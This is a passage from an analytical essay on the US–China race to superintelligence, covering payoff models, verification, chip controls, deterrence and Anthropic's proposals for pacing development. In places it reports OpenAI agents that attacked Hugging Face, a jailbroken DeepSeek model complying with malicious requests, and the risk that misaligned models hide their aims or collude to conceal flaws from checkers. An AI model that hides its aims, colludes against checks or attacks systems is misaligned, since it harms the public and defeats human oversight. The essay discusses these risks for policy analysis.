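| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now the best choice depends on what each expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back.

1. Holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States, because it gets 4 if China holds back and nothing if China races.
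2. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2.
3. Holding back is better if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means that *p* must be above two-thirds.

If a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, racing is worth 2.5 and restraint 2. At 80 per cent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. Two countries that would both prefer to stop may therefore race because neither is confident enough that the other will stop.

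In the third game, a contested race is worse than losing.

| Restraint always best | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here the United States should hold back whatever China does, even if it is certain that China will race. This requires that a contested race be worse than defeat and that racing alone be no better than mutual restraint. If racing alone were the best outcome, the game would be chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

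If China is certain to race, racing is the best response in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. A country would be safer holding back while its rival races only if a contested race were worse than losing.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In their RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both games from one model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets a reward *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

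When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but also brings a loss of *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff using these invented figures.

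| Choices | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 26 | −4 |

With a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. With a cost of 40, each country does best by matching the other, and should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do so. In this example, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates still comes first one time in five. Restraint guarantees the rival's victory only if it means stopping altogether.

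Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The countries earn something from partial progress, and if one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. In the example with a cost of 10, suppose each round earns a country 2 if both are cautious, 1 if both accelerate and 3 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the threat of punishment keeps both cautious, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 per cent the threat fails, because a country that accelerates may well win before the punishment matters. Agreements are therefore easier to sustain while AGI still looks some way off, although governments feel the least need for them then.

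*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how large the risk of losing control must be before mutual restraint becomes stable. If losing control is *k* times as bad as winning is good, compared with nobody building superintelligence, then racing against a restrained rival is better than holding back only if the risk is below 1/(1 + *k*). This limit is 50 per cent if *k* is 1, which is roughly the risk that Ash thinks would be needed, and 10 per cent if *k* is 9. Fear of defeat does not affect the limit, because a rival that holds back cannot win. It matters only when a country suspects that its rival is racing.

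Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma by starting from the payoffs in the first table and changing three of them:

- They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe.
- They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive.
- They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperating countries could share safety research and reduce the danger of war.

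The first change leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, so showing that a mutual race would be terrible is not enough. The second makes racing alone only as good as mutual restraint, and the third makes restraint clearly better. But the third depends on cooperation working, which Aschenbrenner and Ash doubt.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that states face a trust dilemma, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. They give racing alone a low payoff because they assume that states want to survive rather than conquer. A state that wanted to rule the world would value racing alone more, and might face a prisoner's dilemma instead.

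With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, the threshold is one in three, though they warn that only the order of their payoffs means much. In the earlier example, the threshold was two in three. All three cases are trust dilemmas, so a government that knows it is in one still has to judge how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, and how much worse holding back alone is than both racing.

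### When is restraint best against a racing rival?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does. This follows from their assumption that one accelerating country already brings the whole cost *c*, so a second adds no danger. They list this assumption among the model's limitations and say that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

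*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (May 2026) finds conditions under which a country should pause whatever its rival does. In its model, a country that pauses can still win, and win safely. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. The model's formulas give the following chances for two equally capable countries when luck plays a fairly small part.

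| Choices | US wins safely | China wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| US races, China pauses | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| US pauses, China races | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

If China pauses, racing by the United States lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by about 32 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by about 12 points. The break-even ratio is therefore about 2.6, so the United States should pause if loss of control is more than 2.6 times as bad as defeat. If China races, racing too lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 27 points and raises the chance of catastrophe by fewer than three points, because China's race has already created most of the danger. The break-even ratio rises to almost 10. Between 2.6 and 10, the United States should pause if China pauses and race if China races, so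 the countries are in a trust dilemma.

The higher figure depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If each racing country instead ran its own 15 per cent risk of causing one, whether it won or lost, joining China's race would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 13 percentage points. The break-even ratio would then fall from almost 10 to about 2.6. A government that thought loss of control five times as bad as defeat should then hold back, although it should race if only the winner's AI were dangerous.

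Both assumptions have some merit. The first superintelligence might be able to stop or defeat any that came later, in which case the loser's AI would hardly matter. But a laboratory can lose control of a system before anyone has won. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

A country with a large lead has more reason to be careful. Suppose the United States would win 88 per cent of contests in which both sides took the same precautions. In the original model, it should then pause even against a racing China if loss of control is more than about 2.4 times as bad as defeat. China should pause in response to an American pause only if loss of control is more than 4.6 times as bad. If the ratio is between those two values, the United States pauses and China races. If America leads China "by a lot", as Trump says, it can reasonably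 take precautions that China might not match.

### Whose payoffs count?

All these models treat a country as a single player, but leaders and citizens may rank the outcomes differently. Leaders might lose their power, their freedom or their lives after a foreign victory, while most citizens would survive it. Citizens might therefore prefer losing to a contested race, while their leaders prefer the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* mentions a related problem in the United States, where a party trying to win the next presidential election may make short-term decisions that go against the country's long-term interests. A comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that an individual decision-maker might gamble on superintelligence in the hope of living much longer.

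Leaders can also have reasons of their own for caution. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. A party with this priority might welcome AI that helps it watch citizens but be wary of AI that nobody could control.

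American officials need to know what China's leaders want in order to predict what China will do, but they have to consider what is at stake for the public when they justify their own policy. A government claims an emergency exemption on behalf of its people, so it cannot rely on a danger that mainly threatens its own hold on office.

### Is China racing?

In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cited a review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found nothing in China's public rhetoric, known investments or concentration of resources to support the view that it was racing to AGI. The introduction to Di's essay *China's AI Strategy* describes Chinese leaders as more interested in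 using AI for particular tasks than in pursuing superintelligence, though it adds that Xi Jinping has an almost messianic belief that AI can solve the country's problems.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". To the blogger, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. The companies' plans don't prove that the state is racing, but the government could build on them if it decided to start.

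Chinese statements about the danger are mixed. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in China Daily's interview *Superintelligence development* (2026). In September, after a week of American warnings that AI might destroy humanity, China dismissed them as "fearmongering". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart.

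Then, in mid-November, the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

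The *Qiushi* article could support either side. If Chinese leaders accept its warning about losing control of AI, they have more reason to prefer mutual restraint. But the article, published in the Party's own journal, also describes how AI might suddenly become enormously powerful, and a government that believes this might decide it must not come second. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma requires governments to believe both that AI could become this powerful and that they could lose control of it.

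### Would American restraint change China's choice?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country makes its rival substantially less likely to race by holding back, because racing would give the rival reason to fear defeat and to conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. They are more confident that racing changes what the rival believes about its own incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves.

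Some Chinese experts see American policy as a long campaign against their country. In an interview published by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong traces it from the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei, through Joe Biden's technology controls, to reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning large Chinese AI models. In her view, all three administrations regarded China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI. A Chinese official who agrees with her may doubt that a pause in one American programme signals wider restraint.

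This supports the claim that American actions affect Chinese expectations, but not the claim that China would slow down if the United States did. Chinese companies also compete with one another and want the profits from better models, whatever the American government does. The American government would be taking a risk by holding back, and the size of that risk would depend on what it could learn about China's response.

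The two governments have at least begun to discuss limits. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The blogger jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. A rule about military decisions would do some good but leave both countries free to race to superintelligence. The talks suggest that the leaders are willing to negotiate, but they are weaker evidence that either would stop racing.

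### Verified agreements

A race without safety constraints must also meet the necessity condition, and the most obvious less harmful alternative is an agreement that each side can verify.

In a trust dilemma, inspections can work without being perfect. Suppose the United States thinks there is an even chance that China is secretly racing. It sends inspectors who would detect a secret race half the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that China is holding back rises from 50 per cent to two-thirds, the break-even point in the first trust dilemma. If inspectors who would detect a secret race 80 per cent of the time find nothing, the chance rises to 83 per cent, and the United States should hold back.

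Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare partly because inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement without exposing its other military secrets. This is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a treaty covering all AI would fail. They are more hopeful about one limited to superintelligence, because building it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Informants, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

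This optimism depends on how developers reach superintelligence. If they get there by steadily improving commercial models, inspectors will find it hard to tell when ordinary business becomes a forbidden project. A government might also hide a data centre in an industrial site that already uses a lot of electricity. Katzke and Futerman accept that verification would become harder if developers could train models across many smaller sites, or if better methods greatly reduced the computing power required.

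In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would want to cheat even if it trusted the other, so inspections would not be enough. The penalty for breaking the agreement would have to outweigh the gain from winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but say there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. Sanctions might deter a country that expected a modest advantage but would do little to deter one that expected to rule the world before they took effect.

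### Export controls

The United States can also slow China down by refusing to sell it advanced chips, which does not require any American laboratory to skip a safety test.

The American government has not always treated chips as vital to the country's survival. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would approve licences to export Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued that strict controls might not work and would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. But it based this partly on the view that AI progress had plateaued, which later advances have made outdated. Even if the sales make commercial sense, a government that sells advanced chips to its rival cannot easily argue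 that it must drop its own safety rules to stay ahead.

Controls have two weaknesses. A country that steals a finished model does not need the chips that trained it, though it still needs chips to run it. Controls also add to the pressure that Cai describes, and may convince Chinese leaders that they must race. A government could reduce that pressure, and give China a reason to accept inspections, by offering to relax controls in return.

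### Deterrence and resilience

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. If the threat were credible, even a government determined to race would have to stop, so deterrence is a more direct answer than a treaty to the claim that China will race anyway.

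Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this form of deterrence deserves study but are unsure whether governments should pursue it. As projects improved their defences, sabotage and cyberattacks might stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. A state that wrongly believed its rival was about to finish could then start a war between nuclear powers. Deterrence also works only if everyone knows which projects would provoke an attack. Better methods could eventually make it possible to build superintelligence without large data centres, so deterrence would probably only delay it. And states might train their most powerful systems to outmanoeuvre a human enemy, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. Even so, a few years of delay could be valuable if safety researchers used them well.

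*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This would help most if a Chinese lead brought a large but not overwhelming military advantage. If superintelligence could defeat any defence, as the emergency case assumes, these measures would only give the United States more time.

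Neither these measures nor a race is certain to prevent rival domination. By Lazar's test of necessity, someone who advocates a race without safety constraints would have to compare that race with the best combination of alternatives. That combination might include chip controls, better security against theft and an offer of inspections, backed by the ability to speed up if China cheated. China's response to the offer would also be evidence of whether it would race anyway. A refusal would suggest that it would, but wouldn't prove it, since China might be protecting other military secrets.

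## Can a country move fast and still be safe?

Some advocates of racing deny that a country has to choose between speed and safety. They say the leading country will have better models to study, systems people can rely on, and time to spare when the danger comes. If they are right, the self-defeat objection applies only to a badly run race.

### Spending a lead on safety

Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra work on alignment during the intelligence explosion, then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

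In *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a more detailed version. He would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If governments cannot agree on one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to get as far ahead as they can. When their models are close to superintelligence, these companies should stop together and "burn the lead" on alignment research. Just before a less careful company caught up, they would release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that cannot stop racing.

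The plan works only if the lead lasts longer than the safety work takes. The leading country also has to recognise when to stop and be willing to do it.

Suppose an American laboratory realises that its next model could be dangerous. China is nine months behind, and making the model safe will take six months. If the laboratory stops at once to do this work, it has three months to spare. The table shows how easily it could lose that margin.

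| What happens | Time until China catches up | Time left after six months' work |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 9 months | 3 months |
| The laboratory notices the danger two months late | 7 months | 1 month |
| China advances 50 per cent faster than expected | 6 months | None |
| China steals methods that save it four months | 5 months | 1 month too few |
| China steals the model itself | None | 6 months too few |

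Stealing the model would end the lead and give the thieves a copy of the dangerous version, which its makers had not yet learned to control.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes several ways the real American lead is shrinking. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, because the law controls chip sales but not remote use. Chinese laboratories also use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends, but several of its examples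 come from prosecutors and newspapers.

In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and admitted that such estimates are uncertain. That might be enough for the laboratory in the example. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, even if AI does some of the safety research. If so, no lead that the United States is likely to have would be long enough. A shorter lead could still help, because six months of work might reduce the risk without removing it. But the leader would then be releasing a system it knew to be dangerous, because a rival was about to release another.

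A country's lead is also different from a company's. In the critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use up. Even if American companies are nine months ahead of China, the leading company cannot safely spend nine months on alignment if another American company is three weeks behind it. All the companies would have to stop at once, which competition law might forbid and only the government could enforce.

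### Recognising the moment and stopping

There will be no clear signal when a model becomes too dangerous to develop further. OpenAI took almost two months to connect the early warnings about its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. If AI is speeding up its own development, a delay that long could take up most of the time available to respond.

The evidence at the critical moment will probably be ambiguous, and a company that has spent years getting ahead will have strong reasons to read it favourably. Geoffrey Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a promise to pause if others do requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others are doing, which companies tend not to do. A promise to stop on the brink of superintelligence would depend on evidence at least as unclear.

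The leader would also be most tempted to continue then, because it would be closest to winning. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to stop. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause makes this failure easier to imagine. A plan that depends on later restraint would be more convincing if the leader bound itself now, for instance by supporting a law that let a regulator order it to stop.

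Aschenbrenner's plan also faces two dangers that Katzke and Futerman described: a war started by China to prevent American superintelligence, and a dictatorship in the United States. Rendall and colleagues raise both, and add that the United States would have to either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. The plan also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

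The objection about war is strongest if the lead is large. A lead of a few weeks would not frighten China much or add much safety. A lead of two years might add a good deal of safety, but it would give China far more reason to attack. An American government could reduce this danger by letting Chinese inspectors verify that it had paused to work on alignment, though it would have to show them some of its most valuable secrets.

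Anyone who distrusts their rivals can adopt the same plan. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this criticism in his reply to Alexander, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Alexander's careful plan amounts to the same thing as the cruder nationalist one. In both, people who believe they are the good side hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad side does. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If a Chinese laboratory that distrusted American companies also tried to build a lead to make time for safety work, neither side would get ahead. Alexander can reply that he, too, would rather everyone stopped, and that his plan is for a world in which they won't. But the plan can work for only one side, and every attempt to follow it makes it less likely that everyone will stop.

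### Does alignment research need the newest models?

Alexander wants companies to stop as late as possible because he expects alignment research to go best with the most advanced models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory and small artificial problems. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says that slowing down made little sense even in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

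But Amodei now thinks the argument favours slowing down. In 2020, the need for good models to study was a reason not to stop. Researchers now have such models, so that need is a much weaker reason to hurry towards the next ones. Amodei calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

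An advocate of racing can answer that future models may fail in new ways. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic seems to share this worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), he considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about later ones. If later models present new problems, researchers will eventually have to study those problems, and they will have to build the models before they know how to make them safe. They should therefore approach such models slowly and be ready to stop.

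The newest models could also do some of the research themselves. Thousands of copies could test ideas day and night, and six months of their work might be worth many years of human effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with an earlier OpenAI plan that relied on this. Their colleague Rob Bensinger described the plan as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". A misaligned model asked to design a safe successor might design one that shared its aims.

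How serious this is depends on whether people can check the work. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so it doesn't matter whether the author was honest. Nobody can yet check a training method this way to confirm that it will produce a trustworthy superintelligence. Researchers could have several models look for flaws in one another's proposals, but models with similar training might miss the same flaws, or agree to hide them. AI can therefore speed up the parts that people can check, while the rest still takes time.

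### Two ways to gain a year

Whether racing gives researchers more time depends largely on what the rival does. Suppose the United States, at its present pace, will reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China will reach it in 30. The United States then stops there and studies its models until China catches up.

| Policy | US arrives | China arrives | Research before the US arrives | Research at the brink | Total research |
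|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 24 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| US races, China does not speed up | 18 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| US races, China speeds up too | 18 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Present pace, chip controls delay China | 24 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| US slows down, chip controls delay China | 30 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 36 |

If China does not speed up, racing leaves total research time at 30 months but replaces six months of research on weaker models with six months of research at the brink. That is a good trade if Alexander is right about how much more useful the later research would be. If China also speeds up, by copying American work or by trying harder, racing loses six months of research and gains nothing.

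Slowing China down is better than racing, because it adds six months at the brink without shortening earlier research. Once chip controls are in place, slowing the United States down as well doesn't change the total time, but moves some of it from the brink to the period beforehand. That makes sense if nobody knows exactly where the brink is, because a laboratory that approaches slowly has more chances to notice trouble before it goes too far.

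The example assumes that chip controls do not provoke China into a greater effort. If a greater effort let China catch up three months sooner, the gain would shrink from six months to three.

### Does safety help a country win?

People get little use out of a system they cannot trust. An army would hesitate to put an unreliable AI in charge of its defences. The American navy gained less than it thought from hurrying its Polaris warheads to sea, because many would not have worked. On this view, a country that neglects safety endangers everyone and also loses the race.

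Amodei argues that safety can also help a company compete. He has long called for a "race to the top", which he illustrates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) with an example from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

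Anthropic knows what it asks of its recruits, but it is a less reliable source on why its competitors change. Even if he is right, recruits and customers can reward only the precautions they can see, and they cannot easily tell whether a company would stop training a dangerous model. Other features can also matter more to users, and weak safeguards do not seem to have stopped people from using Chinese models. Leavy (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the Chinese model Qwen, which anyone can download and modify, was downloaded three billion times in six months. According to Anthropic, only three of China's 13 leading laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared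 with 8 per cent for American models.

Amodei also admits that although a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices, it accelerates the whole field by leading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that its idea of the top is still woefully inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent.

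An advocate who relies on this reply can still claim that an emergency requires lower standards, but only for precautions that slow development without making the product more useful. One example is a long investigation of whether a model is hiding its aims.

### Getting the defences ready first

A government can also speed up some technologies and leave others alone, which researchers call differential development. If it pays for better cybersecurity, tools for detecting deception in AI, or faster ways to make vaccines, it may be ready for dangerous AI when it arrives. This approach suits advocates of speed better than a general slowdown because it still calls for faster work on some technologies.

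The browser Firefox is a recent example of defenders benefiting because they had an AI model before attackers did. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them. With its help, the browser's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a hostile government had built such a model first, it could have used the same weaknesses to break into people's computers.

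This supports having a lead, but it also shows that much depends on how the leader uses it. Anthropic held the model back from general release, which gave its partners time to make fixes. If a company released every model immediately to beat its competitors, attackers would get the tool on the same day as defenders, and many organisations take months to install fixes.

Rendall and colleagues think that steering AI towards defence may be more feasible than restricting what it can do, but they say more research is needed on whether this can work for superintelligence. A repaired browser is a good defence against criminals and foreign spies, but it might offer none against a superintelligence that could find weaknesses nobody had thought of, or persuade someone to let it in.

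They are more confident about sharing solutions to alignment. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet officer to launch a missile without orders. Similarly, no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country that discovers how to keep AI under control has good reason to tell everyone.

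The comparison with missile locks is weaker if the rival is the main danger. A lock didn't make a Soviet missile more powerful, but an alignment technique might turn an AI that China would not dare to use into one that reliably obeyed China's leaders. Sharing the technique would lower the chance of losing control of AI but might raise the chance that the rival dominates. Someone who thinks losing control is much worse should still share it, while someone who thinks domination is worse might keep it secret. Methods for detecting a deceptive model are probably safer to share than methods for making one more obedient, though they would also help a cautious dictator.

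### Anthropic tries to do both

Anthropic's proposals in 2026 are the fullest attempt so far to combine these replies. In its May paper, Anthropic wanted democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by holding China back with tighter controls on chips and action against distillation. Chips matter most because the United States is so far ahead in making them. According to a forecast Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

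The paper also argues that a close race would itself be dangerous, because companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a leader with a longer lead can be more cautious. But the paper objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line beyond which one side has won for good. If there is no such line, the case for an emergency is weaker.

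In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reece (2026) quotes its claim that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. Amodei took up the phrase in September.

In that essay Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

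1. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company, with roughly the same access as employees, and report on its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

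Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the call. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had publicly opposed slowing down. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal that weekend.

By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the industry. In his second essay Amodei asked for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and some way of pacing the most advanced AI. He rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

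The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day version and to delay one pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks.

Lifland and his colleagues estimated that the longer waiting period, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing the pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are the middle values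 of very uncertain forecasts. But even if the true figures were three times as large, the voluntary measures would fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

### Criticism from both sides

Leavy calls slowing down in such a race "painful self-sabotage". He thinks the United States could win by reaching superintelligence first or by creating the open model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. A company cannot recall a model that anyone may download, so requiring every model to have an owner who can withdraw it would prevent American companies from releasing open models. Developing countries would then keep adopting Chinese ones.

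The point about open models is fair as it applies to trade and influence, but a popular free model is far from a decisive strategic advantage and gives a country no reason to risk losing control. On superintelligence, Leavy is right that slowing down shrinks the lead if China keeps its pace. If the United States is nine months ahead and works at half speed for a year, it advances by six months while China advances by 12, and its lead falls to three months. To preserve the lead, tighter chip controls would have to slow China by as much. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei asked Congress for three bills for this purpose, and argued that the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

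Slower American progress might also slow China directly. If Chinese laboratories depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic says, they will have less to copy when American models improve more slowly. Someone who attributes China's progress to copying should therefore worry less that an American slowdown would let China race ahead, at least until it caught up.

Chinese critics saw the plan as an attempt to hold their country back. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's eventual cooperation while restricting its chips and openly trying to widen the American lead. This is a serious problem for the third step, because China has little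 reason to join a slowdown that would keep it in second place, and the offer looks worse as the American lead grows. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks talks are most promising when the United States is far ahead. A large lead may well give China more reason to want an agreement, but perhaps not one that preserves the lead.

Other critics doubt that a company in the race can pace it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. He expects embedded evaluators to fail unless the government requires them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators who earned far less than the engineers beside them would eventually apply for jobs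 at Anthropic, while those who earned as much might depend on people with a financial stake in the company. Amodei's second essay partly answers this criticism by asking for a law, which does not yet exist.

Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that a competitor would build it less safely. But he thinks anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, a company that says it cannot stop alone should press hard for rules that would let everyone stop. Landemore (2026) proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier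 AI* that a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity should set the pace, instead of companies or governments.

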